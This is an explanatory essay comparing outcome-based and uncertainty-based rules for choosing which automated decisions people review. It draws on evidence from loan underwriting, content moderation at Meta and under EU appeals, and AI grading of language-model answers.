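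The software now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a decision, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the application at random to an officer, who typically meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer makes the final decision.

The study covers 18,490 loans from 2024. It includes only approved loans because privacy rules prevent the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. The software had recommended rejecting the applicants for 61% of these loans, so officers overrode about 11,000 denials. The sample therefore cannot show what share of all the software's denials officers overrode. That share would be 55% if the software had recommended 20,000 denials in total, but 11% if it had recommended 100,000.

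Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't affect their results. According to the company, officers rarely reject anyone the software approves, so in nearly all the missing cases the officer upheld the software's denial. This argument is reasonable for measuring how officers alter the software's recommendations. But anyone choosing a review rule also needs to know how many wrongful denials the officers upheld and how much time they spent reviewing correct ones.

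Officers also changed the terms of loans. They approved about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with the 127,000 the software recommended, and they charged lower interest over a longer term. The company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if it had followed the software, mainly because the loans were larger. As a share of the money lent, officers added only 0.2 percentage points of profit, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

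Even this small gain depends on assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that if an officer had not overridden a denial, the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, with the same chance of default. The calculation therefore can't show whether officers picked out the good borrowers among the denials. The company lost its principal too rarely for a separate analysis of defaults, partly because it pursues debtors through their relatives, their business contacts and the courts.

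The study is more informative about when officers help. They contributed about 0.5 percentage points more profit on loans where they noted that the borrower's family would support repayment, a fact the software probably lacked. They contributed 1 point less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, and 0.2 points less during the busiest hours of the day. They contributed about 1.5 points less on loans to borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to officers' distrust of algorithms, but these applications are also more complicated.

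In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number they approved. After the change, information about family support and business prospects was more valuable, and hometown ties did less harm. But officers did even worse with borrowers who had other debts, and fatigue appeared to affect them more. A lender that reviews denials can apply some of these findings by letting applicants explain themselves to a reviewer who has no connection with them and has enough time to listen.

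### People against the model on average

The largest of these experiments compared human underwriters with an automated system that one of the ten biggest US car lenders launched in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about two million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2% improvement) and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (a 6.8% reduction). The paper's 2025 journal version gives the same percentage improvements.

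Some of the gap came from incentives. The machine charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, while underwriters had reason to offer low rates to win business from other lenders. The effect of incentives was clearest among high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than the car was worth. The lender required an exception and a higher rate for loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters favoured risky loans just below that limit and charged less for them. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

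These underwriters made decisions in place of the machine rather than reviewing its output. A reviewer who can see the machine's score or phone the applicant might do better. The experiment also has no repayment data on applicants the lender refused. Still, it shows that having a person decide a typical application can make the decision worse, so a lender like this one would need a review rule that finds the exceptions, where a person would decide better.

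*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studies human review of a model's output at LendingClub, a US company that matched borrowers with investors. LendingClub's staff verified some borrowers chosen at random, even when the company's rules did not require it. The paper uses LendingClub's records from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers with identical credit profiles, some of whom had gone through this review.

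Verified borrowers were charged significantly higher interest rates. The increases helped predict defaults, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate. A higher rate can cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether the increases had caused the defaults or reflected existing risk. They concluded that reviewers had mostly detected existing risk. They also suggested that reviewers may have raised some rates out of caution, because they were unsure about the algorithm or wanted to protect themselves.

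These borrowers had not been denied loans, so the result supports checking some favourable decisions, which a rule limited to denials would exclude. Random selection would also have included borrowers the model was confident about. The main doubt is about who completed the review. An essay published by Harvard cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they did not respond. If the dropouts included many people who had lied about their jobs, the study underestimates what verification catches. If sound borrowers went elsewhere, verified and unverified borrowers may differ in ways that credit profiles don't capture.

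### Applications that are hard to predict

Jansen and colleagues also found that underwriters matched the machine on safe, simple loans but fell behind on risky, complex ones. They measured a loan's complexity by the expected size of the error in predicting default, which is close to how uncertainty-based review selects files. For borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts, the machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else.

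This is a problem for both rules, because uncertainty-based review would send people the complex applications and outcome-based review would send them many of the risky ones. The model's errors may be largest on these applications, but people made larger errors on them. A learned deferral system trained on this lender's records would probably leave most of these applications to the model.

Underwriters may have had little to add because they worked from much the same information as the machine. According to an appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the lender gave them guidelines on how to weigh factors such as income and credit score. On a complicated file, a person following those guidelines does the same calculation as the machine, with less capacity for it.

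A field experiment on trade credit had a more encouraging result for reviewers. In trade credit, a supplier delivers goods now and lets a business customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, whose software scores these customers and recommends a credit limit for each. The experiment covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers between them. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider to move the recommended limit up or down. Staff at the other suppliers saw only the recommendation, and their employers' controls often restricted how far they could depart from it.

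Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts to credit limits and fewer but larger increases, and they did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the software had little information. Extra discretion did not help with publicly traded companies or with private ones that used social media.

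The suppliers dealt with these customers regularly, so they probably had information that the software lacked. In one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually in return for the generous terms the supplier had offered from the start. Car loan underwriters rarely have such a relationship with an applicant. Uncertainty-based review therefore seems most promising when the model's uncertainty comes from missing data that a reviewer has or can get. If the data are complete and the outcome is still hard to predict, a reviewer may do no better than the model. A lender could choose files for review by the amount of missing data as well as by the score.

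Discretion led to worse payment by customers that several suppliers wanted. Orders grew much faster at suppliers with the slider, so those suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, and two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. They also could not observe refusals directly, but the results were similar when they counted a customer's disappearance from the records as a refusal.

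A conflict among the model's own reasons is another useful signal. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with help from an algorithm. They varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the benefit varied in size across the four combinations.

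Thinking differently from the algorithm led evaluators to disagree with it more often, but not to make better decisions. They were more likely to rightly disagree when its output was inconsistent, for example if it recommended a refusal but listed mostly favourable factors. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

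Lu also says that the collaboration reduced wrongful denials without significantly increasing risky approvals, which is encouraging for human review of denials. But neither rule, in its usual form, includes a check for contradictory reasons. A lender could add one to either rule, for instance by reviewing the denials with the most contradictory explanations first.

The value of explanations may depend on what else reviewers can see. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company where evaluators did significantly better when they had both plentiful information and machine explanations. The combination made them rethink their judgements and reduced gender bias. In the clinical experiment, by contrast, simple explanations made wrong recommendations more harmful. The results may differ because the loan evaluators had enough information to check the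 explanations.

### When past data stop applying

A sudden change in the economy can reverse the advantage of automated underwriting over human underwriting. Khoei compared the two before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using nearly 180,000 loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders automated more of their decisions above certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise similar, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of automation.

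Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans near the cutoffs defaulted at similar rates. After it began, automated loans became more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within one year, 9.1 within two and 14.3 within three. These differences are large, given that only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. But they apply only to the roughly one in twelve loans whose handling depended on which side of the cutoff the borrower fell. Across all loans near a cutoff, the implied difference after three years is only about one percentage point.

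Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller, shorter loans and lending less relative to the car's value. Khoei suggests that they expected layoffs in certain industries and discounted credit scores that government relief had temporarily raised. Developers needed new repayment data before they could correct the models. The gap later narrowed, which fits this explanation.

Neither review rule would easily have caught the problem. The affected loans were approvals, so reviewing denials would have missed them. Many went to borrowers with fairly good credit scores, so a model trained on earlier years might not have marked them as uncertain. A random check of approvals could have shown, well before the defaults appeared, that underwriters were now using stricter standards than the software.

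Khoei also compared lenders with one another and found that the three-year default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that used both people and software. The difference was greatest among risky borrowers, the group for which Jansen and colleagues had found the machine's advantage to be largest in normal times. The lenders chose their own methods, so other differences between them may have contributed.

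During the pandemic, lenders that already employed underwriters gave them only slightly more of the work, and the automated share of these lenders' loans fell by 2.6 percentage points. Existing staff had little spare time, and new underwriters take a long time to train. A lender that wants people to take over when its model becomes unreliable therefore has to employ and train them beforehand, even if software does better in ordinary years.

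### What the studies answer

The table separates evidence on average applications from evidence on denials and difficult cases. "Difficult" covers several measures, including complexity, missing data and high risk, which overlap with low model confidence but are not equivalent to it.

| Study | Average application | Denials | Difficult cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karlan and Zinman | Not tested | Extra loans to marginal applicants seemed profitable, but officers resisted making them | Marginal denials only |
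| Jansen and colleagues | Machine did better than people | No repayment data | Machine's advantage grew |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers slightly raised estimated profit | Officers overrode many, but the data omit those they upheld | Officers did worse if borrowers had other debts |
| Woo and colleagues | Reviewers detected risk the model missed | No repayment data | No separate result |
| Costello and colleagues | More discretion reduced late payment | Not observed directly | Discretion helped with little-known companies |
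| Wang and colleagues | People and algorithm together did best | Fewer wrongful denials | People helped when the algorithm contradicted itself |
| Khoei | Similar before the pandemic, people better after it began | No repayment data | Fully automated lenders did worst with risky borrowers |

For average applications, whether human review helps depends on the reviewer's role. People who replaced the model in normal conditions made worse decisions than it did, but people who saw its recommendations sometimes made better ones. On difficult cases, people helped most when they had information the model lacked or when conditions had changed. Evidence is most limited for denials, because lenders seldom learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

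None of these studies compares outcome-based with uncertainty-based review. A lender could do so by randomly choosing which files to review among those where the two rules disagree, such as confident denials and doubtful approvals, and then comparing the profit from reviewed and unreviewed files. It would not need to know which refused applicants would have repaid, because a refused applicant brings in no money either way.

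With the invented lender's figures and imperfect reviewers, such a trial would need only 4,400 files from group B and 900 from group D, half of them reviewed, for about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of review in each group. The lender would have to wait for borrowers to repay or default. The trial would show only which rule makes more money. To learn how many wrongful denials each rule leaves uncorrected, the lender would also have to lend to some of the people its reviewers had refused.

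## Evidence from content moderation

A platform can recheck any post it removed against its rules, whereas lenders rarely learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers studying moderation can therefore count wrongful removals as well as missed violations, and test different ways of choosing posts for review on the same data. Whether a post broke the rules is less certain than whether a loan was repaid, though, because it depends on how people interpret the rules.

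### Ranking by toxicity or by uncertainty

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two rules is *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, on discussions between Wikipedia editors to estimate the probability that a comment was toxic. They tested the models on more Wikipedia comments, about 9.6% of them toxic, and on a million comments from around 50 news sites, about 2.5% of them toxic.

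Each model sent between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a simulated moderator that always gave the correct answer, and decided the rest itself. The toxicity rule, which was common at the time, sent the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The uncertainty rule sent those with scores closest to 50%.

The researchers defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. The uncertainty rule raised it by more than 30 percentage points. How much this helps depends on the review budget, because the accuracy of the whole system is

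model's accuracy + share of comments reviewed × review efficiency

A 30-point gain in efficiency adds 1.5 percentage points to overall accuracy when moderators review 5% of comments, but only 0.03 points when they review 0.1%.

Two further measures cover every decision threshold and include the comments that nobody reviewed. One of them, AUROC, is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The uncertainty rule's AUROC was about 0.01 higher than the toxicity rule's. A standard model already scored 0.973 on the Wikipedia comments without any review, which left at most 0.027 to gain there.

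AUPRC is roughly the average precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) across all levels of recall (the share of toxic comments that the system flags). Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision. The uncertainty rule scored about 0.05 higher on this measure. AUPRC is stricter than AUROC when toxic comments are rare. About 97,500 of 100,000 news comments are harmless, and a system that wrongly flags 1% of these loses little AUROC. But those 975 wrong flags are a lot compared with the 2,500 toxic comments.

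### Why the toxicity rule catches up

The moderator found more of the model's errors with the toxicity rule than with the uncertainty rule once the share of comments reviewed reached about 15% for Wikipedia and about 2% for news.

On a hypothetical forum with 10,000 comments, for example, software removes comments that score above 50% for toxicity, but it flags too many harmless ones.

| Toxicity score | Comments | Decision | Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors |
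| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 300 | Removed | 25% | 75 |
| 55% | 300 | Removed | 50% | 150 |
| 40% | 300 | Left up | 20% | 60 |
| 2% | 9,100 | Left up | 1% | 91 |

Moderators with time for 300 reviews find 75 errors if they follow the toxicity rule and read the comments scored at 95%. They find 150 if they follow the uncertainty rule and read those scored at 55%. With time for 600 reviews, they find 225 errors under the toxicity rule, which then covers every removal, and 210 under the uncertainty rule, which adds the comments scored at 40%, where most decisions are right.

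The toxicity rule overtakes the uncertainty rule at 550 reviews, or 5.5% of all comments. If the top three groups were a third as large, as they might be on a site with fewer toxic comments, the crossover would come at about 1.8%. Kivlichan and colleagues likewise link the earlier crossover on news sites to the lower share of toxic comments there.

Calibrated scores would prevent the crossover, because the comments scored closest to 50% would then always be the most likely errors. In the invented forum, the software is wrong about 25% of the comments it scores at 95%, whereas calibrated software would be wrong about 5% of them. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute their result to the models' tendency to call harmless comments toxic more often than they call toxic comments harmless. A standard model classified 96.3% of the news comments correctly, fewer than the roughly 97.5% that a system that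 flagged nothing would have got right.

The toxicity rule found more errors at one threshold but did not have a higher AUROC, which takes all thresholds into account. However, its accuracy was higher on the Wikipedia comments when the moderator reviewed more than 10% of them. A platform that can review a large share of comments and has a model that removes too much may therefore do better by checking the removals.

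#### How close this is to outcome-based review

Ranking by toxicity resembles outcome-based review because it starts with removals. But with a small review budget, moderators see only the removals the model is most confident about. If the invented forum reviewed a random 300 of its 600 removals, moderators would find about 113 errors, more than the 75 under the toxicity rule but fewer than the 150 under the uncertainty rule. With more than 600 reviews, moderators using the toxicity rule would also check comments the software left up, which a rule limited to removals would exclude.

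The toxicity rule also makes more sense on sites where only a person may remove a comment. Moderators there are looking for violations rather than the software's mistakes, so they should start with the comments most likely to break the rules. For such sites, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of high-scoring and uncertain comments. Their experiment is good evidence that uncertainty is the better guide when few comments can be reviewed, but it did not test a random sample of removals.

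The assumption that moderators are always right probably favours the uncertainty rule. Some comments score near 50% because people disagree about whether they are toxic, and a real moderator may judge those comments little better than the model does. Gizmodo describes a case about three posts on abortion that was decided by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Six of the seven human moderators who had looked at the posts made the wrong decision, and Meta could not explain why because it does not require reviewers to record their reasons.

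### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Newer moderation systems use large language models, which can apply a written policy to a post. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong (*LLM Performance Predictors*). They tested this with seven language models on English texts and nine on short videos in 12 languages.

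The language model answered yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", the last meaning that the policy did not clearly cover the case. The second model estimated the chance that the answer was right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive. Posts with an estimate below a threshold went to a person. This is uncertainty-based review with a trained confidence score rather than learned deferral, because it does not estimate how well the person would do.

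Let M be the cost of an error that nobody catches and R the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues calculated the total cost as

M × missed errors + (R − M) × caught errors + R × needless reviews

A review is needless if the language model was already right. The researchers based R on reviewers' time and pay, and M on the customers a business might lose because of an error. They set R at about 0.64 times M.

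For GPT-4o mini on text, the trained predictor reduced the cost from $132 with the best plain confidence score to $38, and the number of posts sent to people from 331 to 148. The predictor also had the lowest cost for the other six language models tested on text. Its advantage on video was smaller and less consistent, as the selected results below show.

| Language model | Material | Trusting the model throughout | Best plain confidence score | Trained predictor |
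| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Text | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| GPT-4o | Text | $127 | $74 | $51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Text | $127 | $122 | $77 |
| GPT-4o mini | Video | $42 | $37 | $22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Video | $42 | $80 | $45 |
| Qwen3-32B | Video | $42 | $47 | $47 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Video | $42 | $38 | $39 |

On video, the trained predictor was clearly cheaper than plain confidence for four of the nine language models and within $2 of it for the other five. In four of the 16 tests, every plain confidence score cost more than accepting all of the language model's decisions without human review. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, using plain confidence sent 54% of the videos to human review, which cost more than it saved. The trained predictor also cost more than accepting all of the model's decisions in two of the video tests.

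#### A problem with the cost formula

These figures overstate the savings because the formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice. When a reviewer catches an error, the company pays R and avoids M, so it gains M − R, or 0.36M. In the formula, a missed error costs M and a caught one costs R − M, a difference of 2M − R, or 1.36M.

Because a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, under Chow's rule a review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 64%. The paper's other results imply that in GPT-4o mini's text test, about 70% of the posts the predictor sent for review were errors, compared with about a third under plain confidence. If each missed error costs M and each review costs R, the predictor's total is about $125, compared with $127 for trusting the model on every post and more than $200 for plain confidence.

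The predictor was therefore much better than plain confidence at finding errors, but at these costs it saved almost nothing compared with no review. It might have saved more if the researchers had chosen its threshold with the corrected formula. If reviews were cheaper, at a tenth of the cost of an error, both methods would cut the total cost by roughly half or more.

Bachar and colleagues also fixed the number of errors in each test, at 150 for text and 45 for video, and left out some correct answers. A platform whose language model makes fewer mistakes would have more needless reviews.

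Leaving out the "inconclusive" answers raised costs, most visibly for two of the Gemini models. These answers may be useful even where they save little money. A platform could send posts with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and rewrite its policy if many posts fall outside the definitions. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering didn't help, because it made them more confident without improving their calibration.

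### Meta's record on wrongful removals

A platform that limits review to removals still has to choose which ones to review. Meta has used outcome-based review for some time, through a queue for rechecking removals. In one Oversight Board case, a post that needed a reviewer who could read Urdu was never rechecked because Meta's software had given other removals higher priority and the company had limited reviewer capacity for that market. Fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on the queue in mid-2022.

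In January 2025 Meta changed its content moderation to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and required higher confidence and sometimes several layers of review before removing content. It limited its own searches for violations mainly to illegal and severe content, and relied more on user reports for the rest.

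Meta also began using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to be violations. Meta thus added checks on removals, as outcome-based review would, and used the models' confidence to decide which other posts reviewers could skip.

The table shows removal precision, which is the share of removals that were correct, and prevalence, which is the estimated share of content views that go to violating content.

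| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Perhaps 10% to 20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher, no figure given | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
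| Summer 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to reviewer training and labelling |
| Late 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Spring 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The best evidence of a trade-off is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes the rise in violent content on Facebook to the changes that reduced mistakes. Meta then took further measures to limit the increase. Most other kinds of violation stayed at about the same level, so the changes did not lead to a general rise in harmful content.

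#### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

When a platform removes fewer posts, the number of mistaken removals can fall by a larger percentage than the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and later removes 370, 37 of them wrongly. Mistakes have fallen by about 75%, but the error rate has fallen only from 15% to 10%. Correct removals have also fallen, from 850 to 333.

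Meta's published figures fit this pattern. In the first quarter of 2025, the company acted on less content across a range of policy areas, and users appealed less often. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the worldwide error rate at about one removal in ten, at the lower end of the company's estimate for December 2024. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the earlier estimate left out large spam attacks and the falls of 50% and 75% apply only to the United States. But they suggest that fewer removals account for much of the improvement.

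Even if only one removal in ten is a mistake, the total is large. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company measures accuracy. Reviewers label random samples of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Because the samples include only removed content, this check cannot detect missed violations. A platform could raise its precision to nearly 100% by removing only the most obvious violations.

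#### Why this is not a clean test

Meta changed its thresholds, detection software, use of user reports and review process at about the same time. If mistakes fell because a higher threshold left more borderline posts up, the extra review may have contributed little. Meta also hasn't made clear how much of the extra review was human.

The measurements also changed. In the third quarter of 2025, better training changed how reviewers labelled samples, which raised the reported prevalence of several violations. In the fourth quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company also said its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so part of any difference between 2025 and 2026 could come from the new method.

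Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise in violent content on Facebook and Instagram to world events. It attributes a drop in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, to the use of language models. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody outside Meta can test them by comparison with posts handled the old way.

Meta could isolate the effect of extra review by randomly choosing half of the posts its software is about to remove and having a person check them first. Experts who did not know which posts had been checked could then label samples from both halves. A second experiment could do the same with posts near the decision threshold, including posts the software would leave up.

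### Moving review from people to AI

In March 2026 Meta announced a much larger change. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut its use of outside moderation firms and rely on more advanced AI to find and remove violations. Meta said it would switch only where AI had consistently outperformed its existing systems in tests. In early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80 languages.

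*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a plan for language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, which isn't necessarily the same as replacing 90% of the staff.

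heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says that the new systems' training data included people's decisions on appeals. If people review fewer posts, Meta will have fewer new decisions to train and test its models on, particularly for new slang or a recent conflict. It would then need to keep some human review to collect this data, even where AI makes fewer mistakes than people.

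#### What staff and users report

Some Meta employees say the change has gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their November interviews with the Guardian. They said that teams had lost about half their staff, and that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

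bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. A count like this can rise because more people report takedowns to the group, so it is weak evidence about Meta's error rate.

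Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also denied political bias and said that users can appeal. The reply and the complaints could both be accurate. AI might do much better than people on common scams in English but worse on political satire in a language with little training data, and still do better on average.

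As in lending, average performance doesn't show which posts people should still check, because people may do better than the AI on those where it is unsure.

Meta's precision figures show no general drop in the accuracy of removals during the first months of the change. On Instagram, precision rose from over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026. But these figures end before the employees spoke to the Guardian, and they combine all languages. They also measure decisions about content, so they may not reflect mistaken account bans.

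Account bans have led to some of the strongest complaints. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English online to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over supposed fraud. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

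In another case, hackers took over the accounts of the head of a community group, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, but without success until the New York Times intervened. A model that looks only at what an account posts may be confident about the violation but has no information about who was responsible. The owner can supply that information if someone listens to her, which supports reviewing adverse decisions even when the model's confidence is high.

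Meta says that its older tools, not the new AI, banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases don't show that the new systems are worse than the old ones. But they do raise doubts about how Meta handles appeals. Meta has said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin reports that users received automated rejections. If an automated system rejects an appeal before a person sees it, the promise of a human decision is of little use to the account's owner.

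### What appeals reveal and what they hide

EU law requires large platforms to publish figures on complaints, which are another way to look for errors. The European Commission's 30% reversal rate is one of several such rates, which vary widely depending on the cases included.

| Cases | Who chose them | Share found wrong or reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removals, mid-2026 | Meta, by sampling | About 9% |
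| Decisions appealed to platforms over two years | Users | 30% |
| TikTok and Meta removals appealed in late 2024 | Users | 35% |
| Complaints to very large platforms, late 2025 | Users | 39% |
| Appeals by Tumblr users, 2025 | Users | 42–43% |
| Disputes decided by Appeals Centre Europe, to August 2025 | Users who took the dispute outside the platform | More than 75% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, which reports that users challenged 16 million removals. The figure for late 2025 comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own reports and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these, so the total is weak evidence about smaller platforms. The figure for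 Appeals Centre Europe comes from MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

The rows cover different platforms and periods, but differences in which removals users appeal probably explain much of the range in reversal rates, from 9% to more than 75%. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrongful, and users appeal 100 of the 1,000. If 35 of the appealed removals are wrongful and reviewers reverse those 35, the reversal rate is 35%, although the overall error rate is 10%. The other 65 wrongful removals are among the 900 that nobody appealed.

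The approval rate for appeals also depends on whether duplicates are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,255 user appeals in the first half of 2025, or 43% of those it received. Another 19% were duplicates, and excluding them raises the approval rate to 52%. In the second half of the year, Automattic approved 42%, or 47% without duplicates. The rate therefore fell by one percentage point with duplicates included and by five without them.

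Users also need to know that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe has complained that platforms do too little to tell them and do not always cooperate with the Centre. Some users will give up before they reach an outside body, and others will open a new account.

The largest gap concerns posts a platform leaves up. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026 and repeatedly found both wrongful removals and hateful posts that platforms had failed to remove. But the centre can find a missed violation only if someone disputes the platform's decision. Few people seem to do so, judging by Tumblr's figures. In the first half of 2025, Tumblr received more than 7,600 appeals from users about their own posts or accounts but only 161 from people who had reported someone else's content, and it approved none of the 161.

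Such appeals can undercount missed violations, since people may never report them. Sampling, as in Meta's prevalence estimates, is a better guide to their number.

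## Reviewing language models' answers and agents' actions

In moderation and many other jobs, language models now judge text that people used to judge. AI developers also have models grade other models' answers, because training and testing need far more grades than people can supply. The developers must then decide which answers a person should grade. A similar decision arises with AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, browse the web or send email for a user. An agent that waited for approval before every action would save the user little time.

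### Dividing the grading between AI and people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty-based review on this kind of grading at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI rater split each of 1,918 sentences into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the rater's confidence. They also had 475 people, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, rate the sentences without AI help.

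Overall, the AI was more accurate than people, but it was less accurate than they were when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who rates the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
| --- | --- |
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
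| AI | 87.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see the evidence it found | 91.3% |

The gain from unaided people is small partly because the AI was confident in more than half of its errors, so those errors never went to people for review. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors and that people received about 111 of them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold with the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

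Jain and colleagues did not test outcome-based review, which would send people every sentence that the AI graded as inaccurate. Whether it would help depends on what the grades are for. For a developer who wants to keep false statements from users, the most worrying errors are false sentences that the AI grades as accurate, and people would not review those under this rule.

#### Evidence without a verdict

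The researchers then tested whether AI help made people more accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using different participants for each. Only showing people the AI's search results and chosen quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, made a significant difference. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well.

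People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the help gave no significant benefit overall. This automation bias is especially harmful in this queue because the AI is wrong about 40% of the sentences. Showing people two opposing AI arguments neither misled nor helped them. They may have ignored the arguments, which contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

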